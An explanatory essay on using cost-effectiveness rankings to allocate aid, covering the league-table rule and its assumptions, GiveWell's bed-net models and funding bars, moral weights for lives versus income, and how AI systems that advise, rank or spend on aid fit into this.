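# Cost-effectiveness as a rule for AI systems that allocate aid, and the objections to it

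## The rule of most benefit per dollar and what it assumes

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares uses of a limited budget by estimating how much benefit each yields per unit of resource spent, then ranking them. Health economists use it to decide which treatments a public system should pay for. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to benefit others most with given resources, applies it to charity and foreign aid. AI allocators now use it too. These are AI systems that decide, rank or advise on who receives aid, whether they control the money or only make recommendations.

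An impartial helper counts a benefit to one person the same as an equal benefit to anyone else. Its money, computing power and attention all run out before need does. For example, an hour spent on one village's claim can't be spent on another's. Every use of these resources therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the good they would have done in the best alternative use. United Nations humanitarian appeals for 2025 raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested, according to UN figures reported in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026).

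The best-known institution built on the method is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives, publishes its research and uses it to direct donors' money. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* covers the twelve months to January 2026, in which the organisation raised $616 million and directed $427 million, 39% of it to malaria. GiveWell expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. Its *February 2026 Updates* (2026) gave a plan of at least $500 million in grants for 2026, and GiveWell now thinks the total may approach or exceed $1 billion. Effective altruism covers more than global health, and Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, a reply to a critique by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, reject the idea that it amounts to utilitarianism applied to that field. But the method's steps are easiest to see in health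 charities.

### The rule and its proof

The rule is to rank the options by benefit per unit of cost, fund the top one until it can use no more money, then move to the next, and stop when the budget runs out. Health economists call the ranked list a league table. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* describes the same procedure but ranks the options by cost per unit of health benefit, lowest first.

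Suppose an allocator has $100,000 and three programmes to choose from. Programme A yields 10 years of healthy life per $1,000 and can use up to $60,000. Programme B yields 6 years per $1,000 and can use up to $80,000. Programme C yields 1 year per $1,000 and can use any amount. Under the rule, the allocator gives $60,000 to A and $40,000 to B, which yields 840 healthy years. Splitting the money equally among the three would yield about 567.

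An exchange argument proves that no other split does better. If an allocation spends the whole budget but departs from the rule, some money must sit in an option where a dollar does *q* units of good while another option, where a dollar does a larger number of units, *p*, still has room. Moving *x* dollars from the worse option to the better one raises the total by *x*(*p* − *q*), so the original allocation was not the best. Each such move, made as large as possible, either fills the better option or empties the worse one. After finitely many moves no improvement remains, and the money is where the rule would have put it.

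The last programme to get money also sets the threshold for any new programme. In the example, that is B, so a new programme has to provide more than 6 healthy years per $1,000. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* explains that health economists treat the ratio at this cut-off as the opportunity cost of funding anything new.

Constant returns are a simplification. A's first $20,000 might reach the worst-hit villages, and the rest might achieve less. The allocator can handle this by dividing A into slices and ranking them by marginal benefit, meaning what the next dollar achieves, rather than by the average over dollars already spent. This works as long as returns fall. If they rise, the allocator may have to fund a less effective slice before it can fund a more effective one. League tables also assume that options are independent, as *Designing an optimal HIV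 programme for South Africa* states explicitly when it describes the conventional method. But condoms that prevent an HIV infection also remove a case that drugs would have treated, so the two programmes together achieve less than the sum of their separate figures.

Benefit per dollar determines the ranking only when money is the only scarce input. If nurses are scarce too, a programme that costs little may still need many nurses. The standard solution is to value each scarce input at the benefit one more unit would make possible, then compare each option's benefit with the total value of the inputs it uses. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* starts from an optimisation of this type for health systems. An AI allocator would also need to value compute and the time of the people who check its work. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* makes a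 similar point to business customers, advising them to count the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors.

### What the proof takes for granted

The exchange argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its premises. Most objections to cost-effective aid are objections to one or more of these premises.

- Benefits fit on one scale. Subtracting *q* from *p* makes no sense if one is in lives and the other in income. The helper needs moral weights, numbers that state how much one kind of benefit counts relative to another, and critics ask whose numbers they are. According to the alienation objection, recipients become objects of someone else's calculation and have no say in it.
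- The estimates are accurate. Moving the money helps only if the option that looks better is better. Working out what aid caused is hard, and the option with the highest estimate is often the one whose errors ran in its favour, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse.
- The figures include every important effect. The streetlight objection is that quantified methods favour what is easy to measure over what matters. The systemic change objection is that they neglect reform of the institutions that cause need. A more radical worry, cluelessness, is that nobody has an adequate basis for judging whether an act's total effects, indirect ones included, are better than those of the alternative.
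- Options are divisible. Political reform strains this assumption as well, since half a law helps nobody, though a donor can often think of a contribution as buying a small chance of the whole law.
- Only the total matters. The gain *x*(*p* − *q*) is the same whoever receives it. On the priority view a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is. An allocator can build that into its weights. Rights are harder to build in, because a right can forbid a move however much the move would add to the total.
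- The helper owes nobody special treatment. Moving a dollar takes it away from someone. If the helper made that person a promise, or the person is standing there asking, many people think the claim is stronger than that of a stranger who appears only in a statistic.

Of these six assumptions, divisibility is the easiest to deal with. Suppose the budget is $100. Option X costs $60 and yields 66 units of good, while Y and Z cost $50 each and yield 50 units each. X ranks first, at 1.1 units per dollar, but buying it leaves $40, which is too little for either of the others. Y and Z together would have yielded 100 units. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* equates the league table with the "greedy" method of solving it, which is fast but sometimes wrong. The greedy method never loses more than the benefit of the first option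 that didn't fit, so a funder that makes many small grants can mostly ignore the problem.

### Ord's moral case

The proof shows that following the ranking does more good, but not how much more. If programmes differed by a tenth, ignoring the ranking would be a minor fault. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the fault is enormous. He compares two ways to spend $40,000 on blindness. It could pay for one guide dog in the United States, including training for the dog and its owner. The same money could pay for surgery in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, in more than 2,000 people, at under $20 per patient cured.

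Ord admits that few budgets allow that choice, so the essay turns to a 2006 compendium, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, or DCP2. It rates 108 health interventions by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they prevent. A DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A condition that makes someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early accounts for 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs, where 0.333 is the weight for deafness. The interventions prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best prevented about 15,000 times as many DALYs per dollar as the worst and 60 times as many as the median. Even among interventions for HIV and AIDS, education for high-risk groups was rated 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

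A person can accept the rule of most benefit per dollar without being a utilitarian. Ord argues that every plausible ethical theory gives some weight to consequences, and here the consequences are thousands or millions of lives. Rights and virtue do not count against the rule in such cases. Equity sometimes does, but treating a million people in a fairly affluent city, when some of that treatment could have gone to poorer villages, is not unfair enough to cancel 99% of the value. Disagreements over disability weights might change a figure by a factor of two, which would barely affect a ranking whose entries differ by a factor of a hundred.

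The appeal of funding whatever gives the most benefit per dollar depends almost entirely on how much better the best option is. If it is 60 times better than the one a funder would otherwise choose, very little can outweigh the difference. If it is only three times better, giving extra weight to the worst off or keeping a promise to patients already in treatment might well reverse the choice.

### Doubts about the spread

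Ord allowed for error. Even if the best interventions were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, a factor of 150 would still separate them. But one error in DCP2 was larger than that allowance, and it had come to light two years before his essay. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* recounts that in 2011 GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate for treating intestinal worms, which ranked second in the compendium, and found five mistakes. One was a disability weight of 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness, for a small loss of IQ that should have had a weight of 0.024. Correcting all five raised the cost of preventing one DALY from $3.41 to $326.43. In Ord's units, that is a fall from about 293 DALYs per $1,000 to about 3, from near the top of the chart to below its median. GiveWell considered the corrected figure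 too high and put its own estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY.

Giving What We Can, which Ord founded, has since stopped using the DCP2 data to show how much charities differ. It cites the errors as one reason in *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons*. The other reason is that the data describe the average cost-effectiveness of a type of treatment, while a donor needs to know the marginal benefit of giving to a particular charity. The organisation still defends the general claim that a few options far outdo the rest.

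The fullest check is *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises. It brings together data on health, education, social policy and climate. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of options were 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The mean is the fair comparison for a donor who would otherwise pick at random, because a random pick will sometimes be one of the best options. The article lowers the estimate to 3 to 10 times to allow for errors that make some options look better than they are, and because other funders have already taken some of the best opportunities. This adjustment is more a judgement than a calculation. The figure for malaria bed nets fell sharply, from 90 DALYs averted per $1,000 in DCP2 to the roughly 6 implied by GiveWell's 2022 estimates.

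Comparisons across countries and causes still produce very large ratios. The Happier Lives Institute measures charities in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a one-point gain in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. The institute's top five charities averaged 66 times as many WELLBYs per dollar as the British charities in its sample. Its best guess is that the best charities are 1,000 times as cost-effective as standard ones, but that relies on quick estimates for guide dogs and homelessness. Much of the gap comes from prices. A course of therapy costs about $1,200 per person in the British health service, while a charity in Uganda runs a group version for about $45. Brian Tomasik suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within one field.

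These estimates conflict less than they seem to, since the large ones compare across countries and causes, while the small ones mostly compare programmes within a single field. Ord's argument still largely applies to an allocator that is free to choose between countries. An allocator with a fixed list of malaria programmes faces much smaller differences in cost-effectiveness, which moral objections can outweigh far more easily.

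### Falling aid budgets and AI allocators

Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Final figures are due in December 2026. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%, and the OECD projects a further 5.8% decline in total aid in 2026. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in direct response to the cuts, roughly a thousandth of what official donors withdrew, so private money on that scale cannot replace the lost aid.

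Nowak argues that, with less money to share out, prioritisation at scale can't be done manually and is moving into software. How much this matters depends on what the software is allowed to do.

An AI that advises leaves the choice to a person. The Development Finance Observatory, a public platform for data on aid and debt, offers AI agents that help users answer questions. A chatbot that suggests charities to a donor gives more direct advice, and tests suggest that some models lean towards the charities effective altruists favour. The donor can overrule the advice and consider promises and loyalties that the system has no information about. But a model that gives thousands of donors the same answer may direct more money to a charity than it can use well, so that an extra dollar does less good than the model stated.

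An AI that ranks puts people or programmes in order for someone else to approve. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. According to figures Nowak cites, it missed 53% of eligible households in its rural evaluation, while the geographic methods open to the government would have missed 55% to 67%. Novissi ranked by predicted poverty, which matches a ranking by benefit per dollar only if every household costs the same to reach and poorer ones gain more from the same transfer. Nowak's own AllotNet, so far trained only on synthetic data, is a model that orders aid cases under the principle that the machine may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. This safeguard is sensible but weaker than it sounds, because when money runs out before the queue ends, everyone left in it has in effect been refused. European Union law treats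 AI that assesses eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk and requires human oversight, but a charity ranking its own caseload falls outside that category unless it acts for a public authority.

An AI with authority to spend can commit money within limits its owner sets, and nobody reviews each payment before it goes out. The owner therefore has to put any duties to particular people, and any doubt about the estimates, into the system's instructions beforehand.

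## Estimating what a dollar of aid achieves

An allocator needs an estimate of each programme's benefit per dollar before it can rank them, and producing those estimates is most of the work. GiveWell mostly starts its models by multiplying the size of the problem by the number of people a given sum can reach and by the share of the problem that the programme removes for each person. It then adjusts the result for other benefits, the charity's own performance and what other funders would have done. Mosquito nets in Uganda are a good example because GiveWell has published nearly every step of the calculation.

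Two simplified versions of the Uganda model date from December 2023. The version in GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives a final result of 18 times the value of giving poor people cash, but the figures in its table are inconsistent. At $22 per child, $1,000,000 would reach about 45,500 children, but the table lists 65,838. According to a footnote, the table is partly copied from a model that was not yet public, and the final estimates may differ. The result of 18 probably doesn't depend on the 65,838 figure, because the other rows give about 16 or 17 with 45,500 children and 23 or more with 65,838. The figures in the version in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) are consistent, and they give a final result of 15.5.

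### One million dollars of nets in Uganda

A net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver, excluding about 20 cents of government staff time and other in-kind help. GiveWell assumes that households use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of those people are under five, the age group at highest risk from malaria. The cost per young child is therefore 4.25 ÷ (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), or about $22, so $1,000,000 provides nets for about 45,000 young children. Assigning the whole cost to children under five is only an accounting step, because the benefits to everyone else are counted later.

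Nets tear and their insecticide fades, so a campaign every three years gives less than three years of protection. GiveWell estimates that one common brand provides 0.98 of the protection found in the original trials in its first year, 0.77 in its second and 0.52 in its third, which adds up to 2.27 years. Accounting for less durable brands and nets that families already own lowers this to 2 years. After these adjustments, the million dollars buys about 90,000 child-years of protection.

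Without nets, 0.64% of young children die each year from malaria and associated causes. For every malaria death listed in the Global Burden of Disease, a set of modelled estimates of what people die of, GiveWell adds 0.75 of a death listed there under another cause. It does this because malaria control tends to lower child mortality by more than malaria deaths alone would explain. GiveWell calls the 0.75 a highly uncertain best guess, and dropping it would reduce the estimated number of lives saved by 43%.

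A pooled analysis of randomised trials found that handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45%. The effect on a child who sleeps under a net should be larger, since roughly 30% of people in the trials didn't use theirs, but insecticide resistance reduces it. GiveWell estimates a 51% fall in malaria deaths. The grant therefore prevents about 294 child deaths (90,000 × 0.0064 × 0.51), at $3,400 each.

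Comparing this with a programme that raises incomes requires a common unit. GiveWell counts averting the death of a child under five as 116 units of value, one unit being the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The 294 deaths come to about 34,000 units. A million dollars in cash was worth roughly 3,300 units on GiveWell's figures at the time, so the nets look about ten times as good before any adjustment. A starting value of 10.2, which rounds to GiveWell's 10, reproduces the rest of the calculation:

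| Step | Change | Running estimate (multiple of cash) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted among under-fives | | 10.2 |
| Deaths averted among older people, and higher income in later life | Child deaths are 59% of the total | 17.3 |
| Other benefits and downsides | +38% | 23.9 |
| Factors specific to the charity | −4% | 22.9 |
| Government and other resources drawn into the campaign | −0.19% | 22.9 |
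| Funding displaced from other donors | −32% | 15.5 |

Income in later life makes up 32% of the modelled benefit. This estimate comes from two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns. GiveWell has already cut their combined result by 70%, but is still nervous about letting such speculative evidence account for so much of the benefit. The catch-all line for other benefits also deserves close scrutiny from anyone copying this structure, because it adds 38%, which almost cancels the cut for displaced funding.

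GiveWell's staff also give a range for most inputs, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what they believe. When they vary only the effect of nets on malaria deaths across its range, the final estimate runs from 14 to 17 times cash. It runs from 10 to 20 when they vary displaced funding, and from 8 to 21 when they vary the number of children who die of malaria. GiveWell is most certain about the effect of nets, which randomised trials have measured. The death rate adds the most uncertainty because countries with a lot of malaria often keep poor records of causes of death. Better records would probably improve this estimate more than another trial of nets.

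GiveWell estimates the uncertainty in the whole model with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from its range and calculates the result. For the version that ends at 18, half of the results fell between 7 and 27. Both 15.5 and 18 are well within that range, so no decision should depend on the difference between them.

### A newer estimate from Congo

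The Uganda figures show the method, but an allocator making a decision now should take its inputs from the newest workbook for the location. GiveWell (2026) estimates the effect of a $9.6 million grant towards a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At $24 per child, the grant reaches 400,000 young children. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves 300,000. Each net gives 1.5 years of cover, malaria kills 1.1% of unprotected young children a year, and nets halve that rate. On these figures, the grant averts 2,500 child deaths at $3,800 each. GiveWell puts its cost-effectiveness at 9 times the organisation's benchmark before adjustments and 16 times after.

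That is almost the same as the estimate for Uganda, for different reasons. Malaria kills a much larger share of children in Ituri, but the nets wear out sooner and insecurity makes them harder to track. The deduction for factors specific to the charity is 25%, compared with 4% in Uganda. In December 2024 GiveWell had put the same campaign at 19 times the benchmark.

Household surveys offer a partial check on models like this. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports an analysis of 2023–24 survey data from rural, high-malaria parts of the country. Children born in the year after a net campaign had 16% lower mortality. GiveWell's model predicts 28% fewer malaria deaths in the first year, and malaria may account for up to half of all child deaths in such places, so the model implies at most about 14% fewer child deaths overall. The two figures are close, but the confidence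 interval for the survey result includes both no effect and an effect twice the size predicted. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the analysis combines all the birth years after campaigns.

### What would have happened anyway

The 24% of children in Ituri who would have had nets anyway are one part of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the aid. The other part is what other funders would have done, which is harder to estimate. The Global Fund, an international body, pays for much of the world's malaria control. If it would have bought the nets itself, a donor who buys them first frees the Global Fund's money for something else but does not protect any more children.

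A donor's dollar achieves 1 − *p*(1 − *v*) of what it appears to achieve, where *p* is the chance that someone else would have paid and *v* is the good their money does elsewhere, as a fraction of the good it would have done here. If *p* is 45% and *v* is 30%, the loss is about 32%, the same as the Uganda adjustment. Across its net campaigns, GiveWell put the chance that someone else would have paid at 20% to 60% and the resulting deduction at roughly 15% to 40%. Under the formula, these figures imply that the other funders' money does a quarter to a third as much good elsewhere.

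Cuts to official aid lower *p*. After the United States reduced its foreign aid, the Global Fund had less to spend, and GiveWell lowered its displacement figure for Ituri from 15% to 5%. This change alone raised the estimated value of a private dollar there, but higher estimates of lost and unused nets lowered that value by more.

Displacement can be large even when a programme needs money. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant to the charity of that name, the largest GiveWell has made, for nets across Congo from 2027 to 2029. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that only about 46 million more nets will reach people because of it. The Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and is now expected to spend the same sum on delivery alone. The cost per extra net is therefore $6. An allocator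 that divided the grant by the number of nets bought would get $3 and overstate the benefit twofold.

Even the basic facts of a counterfactual can be unclear. GiveWell thinks that roughly 16 of Congo's 26 provinces would have had no campaign without the grant. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that helped pay for the grant, puts the number at 10. GiveWell's figure implies that about 10 provinces would have had a campaign anyway, so the discrepancy may be a slip rather than a disagreement. A grant this large could also change what other funders do later. GiveWell would be supplying about two-thirds of the money for nets in Congo and worries that others will cut their commitments in response.

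Shared costs raise a related problem. GiveWell paid for the Ituri nets in one grant and for their distribution in another, but its model counts the full cost of buying and delivering a net against each grant. GiveWell reasons that when the Against Malaria Foundation buys nets, other funders can usually spend on delivery what they would have spent on nets, so a grant for nets alone adds about as many delivered nets as a grant of the same size that covers both. This reasoning fits Ituri less well, because GiveWell saw only a 5% chance that anyone else would pay for delivery there. If the nets would otherwise have stayed in a warehouse, the distribution grant achieved well over 16 times the benchmark, because it put to use 4.4 million nets that had already been bought.

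### The benchmark multiple

GiveWell reports results as multiples of a fixed benchmark so that it can compare nets with vaccines or clean water. Until November 2025, the benchmark was the estimated value of unconditional cash transfers to poor households by the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell now calculates it from the cost of doubling consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. Both methods give about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so older and newer multiples are comparable.

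GiveWell's multiples no longer show how a programme compares with cash. New research led GiveWell to rate GiveDirectly's cash programme at three to four times the benchmark, so a net campaign rated at 16 times the benchmark (16x) is about four or five times as good as cash. A language model trained on older pages could easily tell a donor that the campaign is 16 times as good as cash.

Other funders use other units, and converting between them takes judgement. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, Coefficient Giving (2025) worked out that 9x on GiveWell's scale was about 2,000x on its own. Researchers from the two organisations had estimated the value of some of the same grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but roughly three times as high for its own grants, which include more research and policy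 work. Agreement between two evaluators about bed nets is therefore weak evidence that they will agree about more speculative grants.

### The funding bar and the next dollar

GiveWell funds programmes that meet a minimum multiple, which it calls its funding bar. The bar serves as the cut-off in a league table, and GiveWell sets it where it expects to have enough money for every programme it finds above the bar. It lowers the bar when it has more money and raises it when it has less money or finds better opportunities.

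The bar is a better guide than the average to what the next dollar will achieve. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants of at least 8x, while the average across the money it granted was about 16x. GiveWell would have funded the best opportunities anyway, so a donor who added a million dollars that year should have expected something closer to 8x.

Large donors can change how much good the next dollar does by giving. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving halves its own bar to 1,000x, or about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, and accepts that GiveWell's next dollar will do less good than before. It wants the two bars to be equal, as the exchange argument requires. GiveWell's bar is 6x. The gap is small next to the threefold disagreement over speculative grants, so it may not be real. On November 30, *$3.5 Billion in Additional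 Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced more money from Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures, which will reduce the good done by the next dollar again.

A funder that raises its bar can stop funding a programme that has not changed. GiveWell's *Lookback* reviews a grant of up to $64.7 million, made in January 2022, for chlorine dispensers at village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's bar was then 8x, but it was considering grants down to 5x, and it rated the whole package at 7x. In August 2024 it decided not to renew the Kenyan part, mainly because the bar had gone up. By September 2025 the bar was about 10x. GiveWell's estimate for Kenya was 4x at the start and is still 4x. Kenya is an imperfect example, though, because 4x was also below the bar in 2022 and the country was funded as part of a package.

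A programme that stayed at 7x throughout would qualify in 2022 and fail in September 2025. Dropping it then would be right if the bar really is 10x, because each million dollars moved from it to a programme at the bar adds as much good as spending another $3 million at the benchmark. In 2026, with the bar at 6x, it would qualify again, but by then it may have closed its offices and lost its staff. If restarting adds 20% to its costs, 7x becomes 5.8x and it fails even the lower bar. An allocator that expects its budget to recover should therefore be reluctant to drop a programme that is expensive to restart. Coefficient Giving's modelling also suggests that global health funders do the most good when they smooth their spending over time.

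The bar also varies from one document to another. The dispenser review gives about 10x for September 2025, while GiveWell's summary of its 2025 grants gives 8x for the year. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly*, a page about a November 2025 grant to test new forms of cash transfer, mentions a separate bar of 6x for programmes that aim to improve livelihoods. Separate bars are hard to reconcile with the exchange argument, unless GiveWell believes its figures for livelihoods leave out some of the benefit.

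### When the scarce resource is compute or attention

The same steps apply when an AI allocator decides how to use its own computing power. Suppose it is about to recommend a $10 million grant at 7x, with the bar at 6x, and could first spend $5,000 on a deeper review, including the time of the people who check it. The size of the problem is the amount of good a mistake would lose. If the grant is actually worth 4x, moving the money to a programme at the bar does as much extra good as $20 million spent at the benchmark. If the review has a 10% chance of finding such a mistake, its expected gain is $2 million on that scale. Giving the $5,000 to a programme at the bar would achieve only $30,000 on the same scale, so the review looks well worth the money.

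The adjustments can reverse that. If human researchers would have caught the mistake four times out of five anyway, the gain drops to $400,000. If the review also has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a grant that is worth 7x, that risk costs $500,000 on average. The review then does more harm than good, almost regardless of what the compute costs.

Those percentages are the missing inputs. The estimates for bed nets draw on randomised trials, surveys of who sleeps under a net, and long conversations with other funders. For most of the things an AI allocator might do with an hour of compute, nobody has comparable evidence about the effect or about what would have happened otherwise. The allocator's owner could fill part of the gap by running short and long reviews of the same past grants and counting how often the recommendation changes. Finding out which recommendation was right is harder.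 GiveWell has the same difficulty with its own adjustments, since it rarely observes the true value of what it is estimating.

Attention to individual people is even harder to value. Suppose an assistant on a charity's advice line can hold only a few long conversations at once. The people it turns away might ask another chatbot, a relative or a clinic, and the charity usually won't know which, so it has no baseline to measure against. The threshold for offering a long conversation also changes much faster than GiveWell's funding threshold, because a long conversation keeps someone else waiting at noon but delays almost no one at midnight, when there is spare capacity. Two people with the same need can then get different amounts of help because they asked at different times.

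## Comparing lives saved, income and wellbeing

The estimate for nets in Uganda valued averting a child's death as much as doubling one person's consumption for 116 years. That figure is a moral weight and could not have come from a malaria trial. Any allocator that chooses between health and income programmes uses such a weight, even if nobody has written it down.

Suppose programme A averts one death for every $5,000, while programme B doubles one person's consumption for a year for every $100. The $5,000 that averts one death under A would buy 50 person-years of doubled consumption under B. An allocator that funds A therefore implicitly values averting a death at 50 or more of those years, and one that funds B values it at 50 or fewer. This break-even weight is the cost of averting a death divided by the cost of a doubled year. At 134, GiveWell's current weight for averting the death of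 a five-year-old, A is about 2.7 times as cost-effective as B.

An allocator that refuses to put a price on life still has to weigh lives against other benefits. In IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a study for GiveWell, about a quarter of Kenyan respondents said no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. An allocator that followed them would give a child's life infinite weight relative to cash transfers, and would never fund the transfers while money could still prevent a child's death, however much that cost. In 2008 GiveWell preferred to find the best programmes under several definitions of value and leave the judgement to donors. A publisher of research can do that, but an organisation that makes grants has to choose between the programmes itself.

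Real choices can fall close to the break-even. By the rough figures in GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, $10,000 would either prevent two child deaths from malaria or double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year. That gives a break-even of 7.5, but this figure counts only the direct effects of cash. GiveWell's newer rating of cash, at three to four times its benchmark, is roughly one unit per $100, the same as B. That raises the break-even to about 50, though some of cash's value may be better health, and preventing malaria has benefits besides preventing deaths.

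### What each scale counts

The disability weights in DALYs run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Researchers derive them by asking people to make hypothetical trade-offs between health states. The number of years lost to a death depends on whose life expectancy the analyst uses. A young child's death from malaria in Kenya counts as 68 years lost by national life tables, but at least 84 in the Global Burden of Disease, which applies one ideal life expectancy everywhere. DALYs omit income, grief and stillbirths, as GiveWell (2020) points out. They also count a year of a disabled person's life as less than a full year, which many people think is unfair.

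GiveWell (2025) assigns weights to consumption, deaths and disability. Its unit is a doubling of consumption rather than a fixed sum, because an extra $100 matters more to someone who has less. A year of healthy life lost to disability counts as 2.3 units. GiveWell got that figure by dividing its value for a death at each age by the years of life remaining, then averaging over ages ten and up. It left out younger children because its weights for their deaths are low relative to the years they lose. At 2.3 units per healthy year, a newborn's death counts the same as losing about 37 healthy years, and a five-year-old's about 58. The units omit autonomy and life satisfaction, and include grief only as far as the people GiveWell surveyed had it in mind when they answered.

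Economists often value life by what people will pay to lower their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $5 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $50,000 to avert one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys or from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The raw figure is higher for rich people because they can afford to pay more, so a comparison between countries should divide it by yearly income. The method leaves out the loss to family and friends unless the person paying considers it, and someone else has to answer for small children. Estimates in poorer countries vary widely. Mahmud (2009) found that people in rural Bangladesh valued a year of life at roughly 62% of a year's income, while Qin and colleagues (2013) found a value of about seven years' income in China. As of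 July 2025, GiveWell had not included this research in its weights.

WELLBYs count anything that changes how satisfied people say they are with their lives. People report how they feel now, so they don't have to predict how they would feel in some other situation, which psychologists find people do badly. WELLBYs omit whatever people value for reasons other than satisfaction. They also assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone. A workshop briefing, The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), raises the further problem that therapy may change how people use the scale as well as how they feel.

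### How GiveWell's weights changed

| Date | Whose death | Years of doubled consumption | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Child under five | 50 | Median of staff views, which ranged from 8 to 100 |
| Early 2019 | Child / adult | 48 / 85 | Staff views |
| Late 2019 | Child / adult | 100 / 100 | Survey in Ghana and Kenya, combined with earlier work |
| 2020 | Malaria death under five / at five or over | 117 / 83 | 60% donor survey, 30% years of life lost, 10% staff |
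| 2025 | Newborn / age one to four / age five to nine / age forty | 84 / 127 / 134 / 86 | The 2019 weights, adjusted for age with the donor survey |

The 117 is an average over the ages at which malaria kills children under five, while 134 is the highest point on a curve that covers all ages, so the difference between them does not show a 15% rise in the value of a child's life. GiveWell already valued preventing a newborn's death at 84 in 2020, which suggests that the curve has barely changed since.

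GiveWell made its one large change to the value of lives relative to income in 2019, when it roughly doubled the weight on a child's death. The people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya had valued lives more highly than GiveWell's staff did. In 2020 GiveWell kept the average of its two malaria values at 100 and only shifted value between ages.

The 60% share for donors is hard to defend as a measure of what helps recipients. GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors, and it acknowledges that they know little about recipients' lives and are not a diverse group. It gave them most of the weight mainly because their answers produced the most plausible curve, and because the other sources didn't distinguish a newborn's death from a one-year-old's. But if GiveWell weights sources by how plausible it finds their results, staff judgement has more influence than its official 10%, which comes from a single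 employee's weights. The Ghana and Kenya survey gave erratic results for individual ages, so GiveWell substituted years of life lost. GiveWell says its approach lacks a clear rationale and plans to revisit it.

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, made a similar change in 2021. It doubled the value it placed on averting a DALY, from the equivalent of raising 100 people's incomes by 1% for a year to that of raising 200 people's. In GiveWell's units, the value rose from about 1.4 years of doubled consumption to 2.9, compared with GiveWell's 2.3. Open Philanthropy cited surveys of recipients, research on life satisfaction and the values other health bodies use. It also wanted to stay close to GiveWell's value, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence. It chose a round number to show how arbitrary any exact figure would be.

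These weights can affect which programmes get funded. GiveWell funds few programmes that aim mainly to raise incomes, and it says that doubling the value of consumption could bring some of them above its funding bar. It used a lower bar for livelihoods programmes, 6x rather than the roughly 8x it used for others, which had much the same effect as valuing income a third more.

### The neutral point and the badness of death

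To put a death into WELLBYs, an analyst has to decide how good the lost years would have been. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) gives a simple formula:

WELLBYs lost = (expected life satisfaction − neutral point) × (life expectancy − age at death)

The neutral point is the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad for a person. This method treats life below that point as worse than death. If a child with a life expectancy of 66 and an expected life satisfaction of 4 dies at age four, a neutral point of 2 gives a loss of (4 − 2) × (66 − 4) = 124 WELLBYs. The loss would be 248 with a neutral point of 0 and −62 with a neutral point of 5, in which case saving the child would count as a harm.

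Nobody knows where the neutral point is. Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute compiled the following estimates, which The Unjournal published. People in Britain gave an average of 1.26 when asked at what level life is no longer worth living, 5.30 when asked at what level satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, and 6.05 when asked for the minimum acceptable level for living another year. A survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain found averages of about 2.4 to 2.5. The British Treasury uses 1.0, which it derives from suicide rates.

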